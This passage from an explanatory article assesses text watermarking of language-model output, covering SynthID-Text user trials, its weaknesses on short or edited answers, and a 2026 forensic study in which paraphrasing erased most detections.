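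The thumbs-up rate differed by 0.01% and the thumbs-down rate by 0.02%. Both differences slightly favoured the watermarked model, and neither was statistically significant. In a smaller test with Gemma 7B-IT, an open Google model, raters compared watermarked and unwatermarked answers to 3,000 questions on five aspects, including correctness and helpfulness. They had no significant preference. With 30 tournament rounds, the watermark added about 0.6% to that model's time per token.

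This is good evidence that users don't notice the watermark in a single answer. It is less precise than the number of responses suggests, because the rates are shares of votes cast and users don't vote on every answer. Votes on single answers also can't show whether different answers to the same question have become more alike. Dathathri and colleagues acknowledge that their chosen setting somewhat reduces the variety of answers.

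The trial compared users' opinions of the text. It did not measure how often the detector recognised the responses, either as Gemini wrote them or after users changed them. Dathathri and colleagues tested edited and paraphrased text separately. They list editing, especially rewriting by another language model, as a limitation, and note that such rewriting usually changes the text significantly.

Google DeepMind (2024) describes the watermark as working best on longer and more varied responses, such as essays and theatre scripts. Many everyday answers are short and factual, and these two weaknesses compound because a short answer has little evidence to lose. The context width of four used in the published experiments is a third weakness. With that width, an editor who changes scattered words in the example above would do far more damage to the watermark than one who rewrites a whole phrase.

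### Evidence on edited text in practice

The most direct recent test is a laboratory study, *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness (2026)*, which examines whether a court could rely on a watermark. It uses the MarkLLM toolkit's versions of KGW, Unigram and SynthID-Text. After paraphrasing, the detectors missed all the KGW and Unigram texts they had previously detected, and 58 of the 59 for SynthID-Text.

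That last count is probably wrong. The study also reports that 69.5% of attacked SynthID-Text passages stayed in the detector's "uncertain" range throughout and that 23.7% moved from "detected" to "uncertain". These shares match 41 and 14 out of 59. If they refer to the same 59 texts, most of the texts were never detected, and the number of losses was nearer 15 than 58. Nearly all of the detected texts still lost their watermark, but the sample is much smaller than it appears.

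SynthID-Text performed poorly in this test even before the attack. The detector recognised only 20% of the watermarked texts, called 80% uncertain, and had a false positive rate of 5.4%. Other tests of the scheme found far higher detection rates on unedited text, so the low rate here may come from this configuration. The study also judged each text separately, while Kirchenbauer and colleagues combined the evidence from several passages by the same writer. The two results are compatible because a paraphrase can hide the watermark in each text even though a large collection of them would still reveal it.

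There appears to be no published figure for how often Google's detector recognises Gemini text that users have edited, paraphrased or translated before publishing, and no equivalent figure for Claude's watermark. In the studies of attacks on SynthID-Text, researchers ran it on open models with their own settings. A different context width, number of rounds or detector could change the results considerably in either direction.
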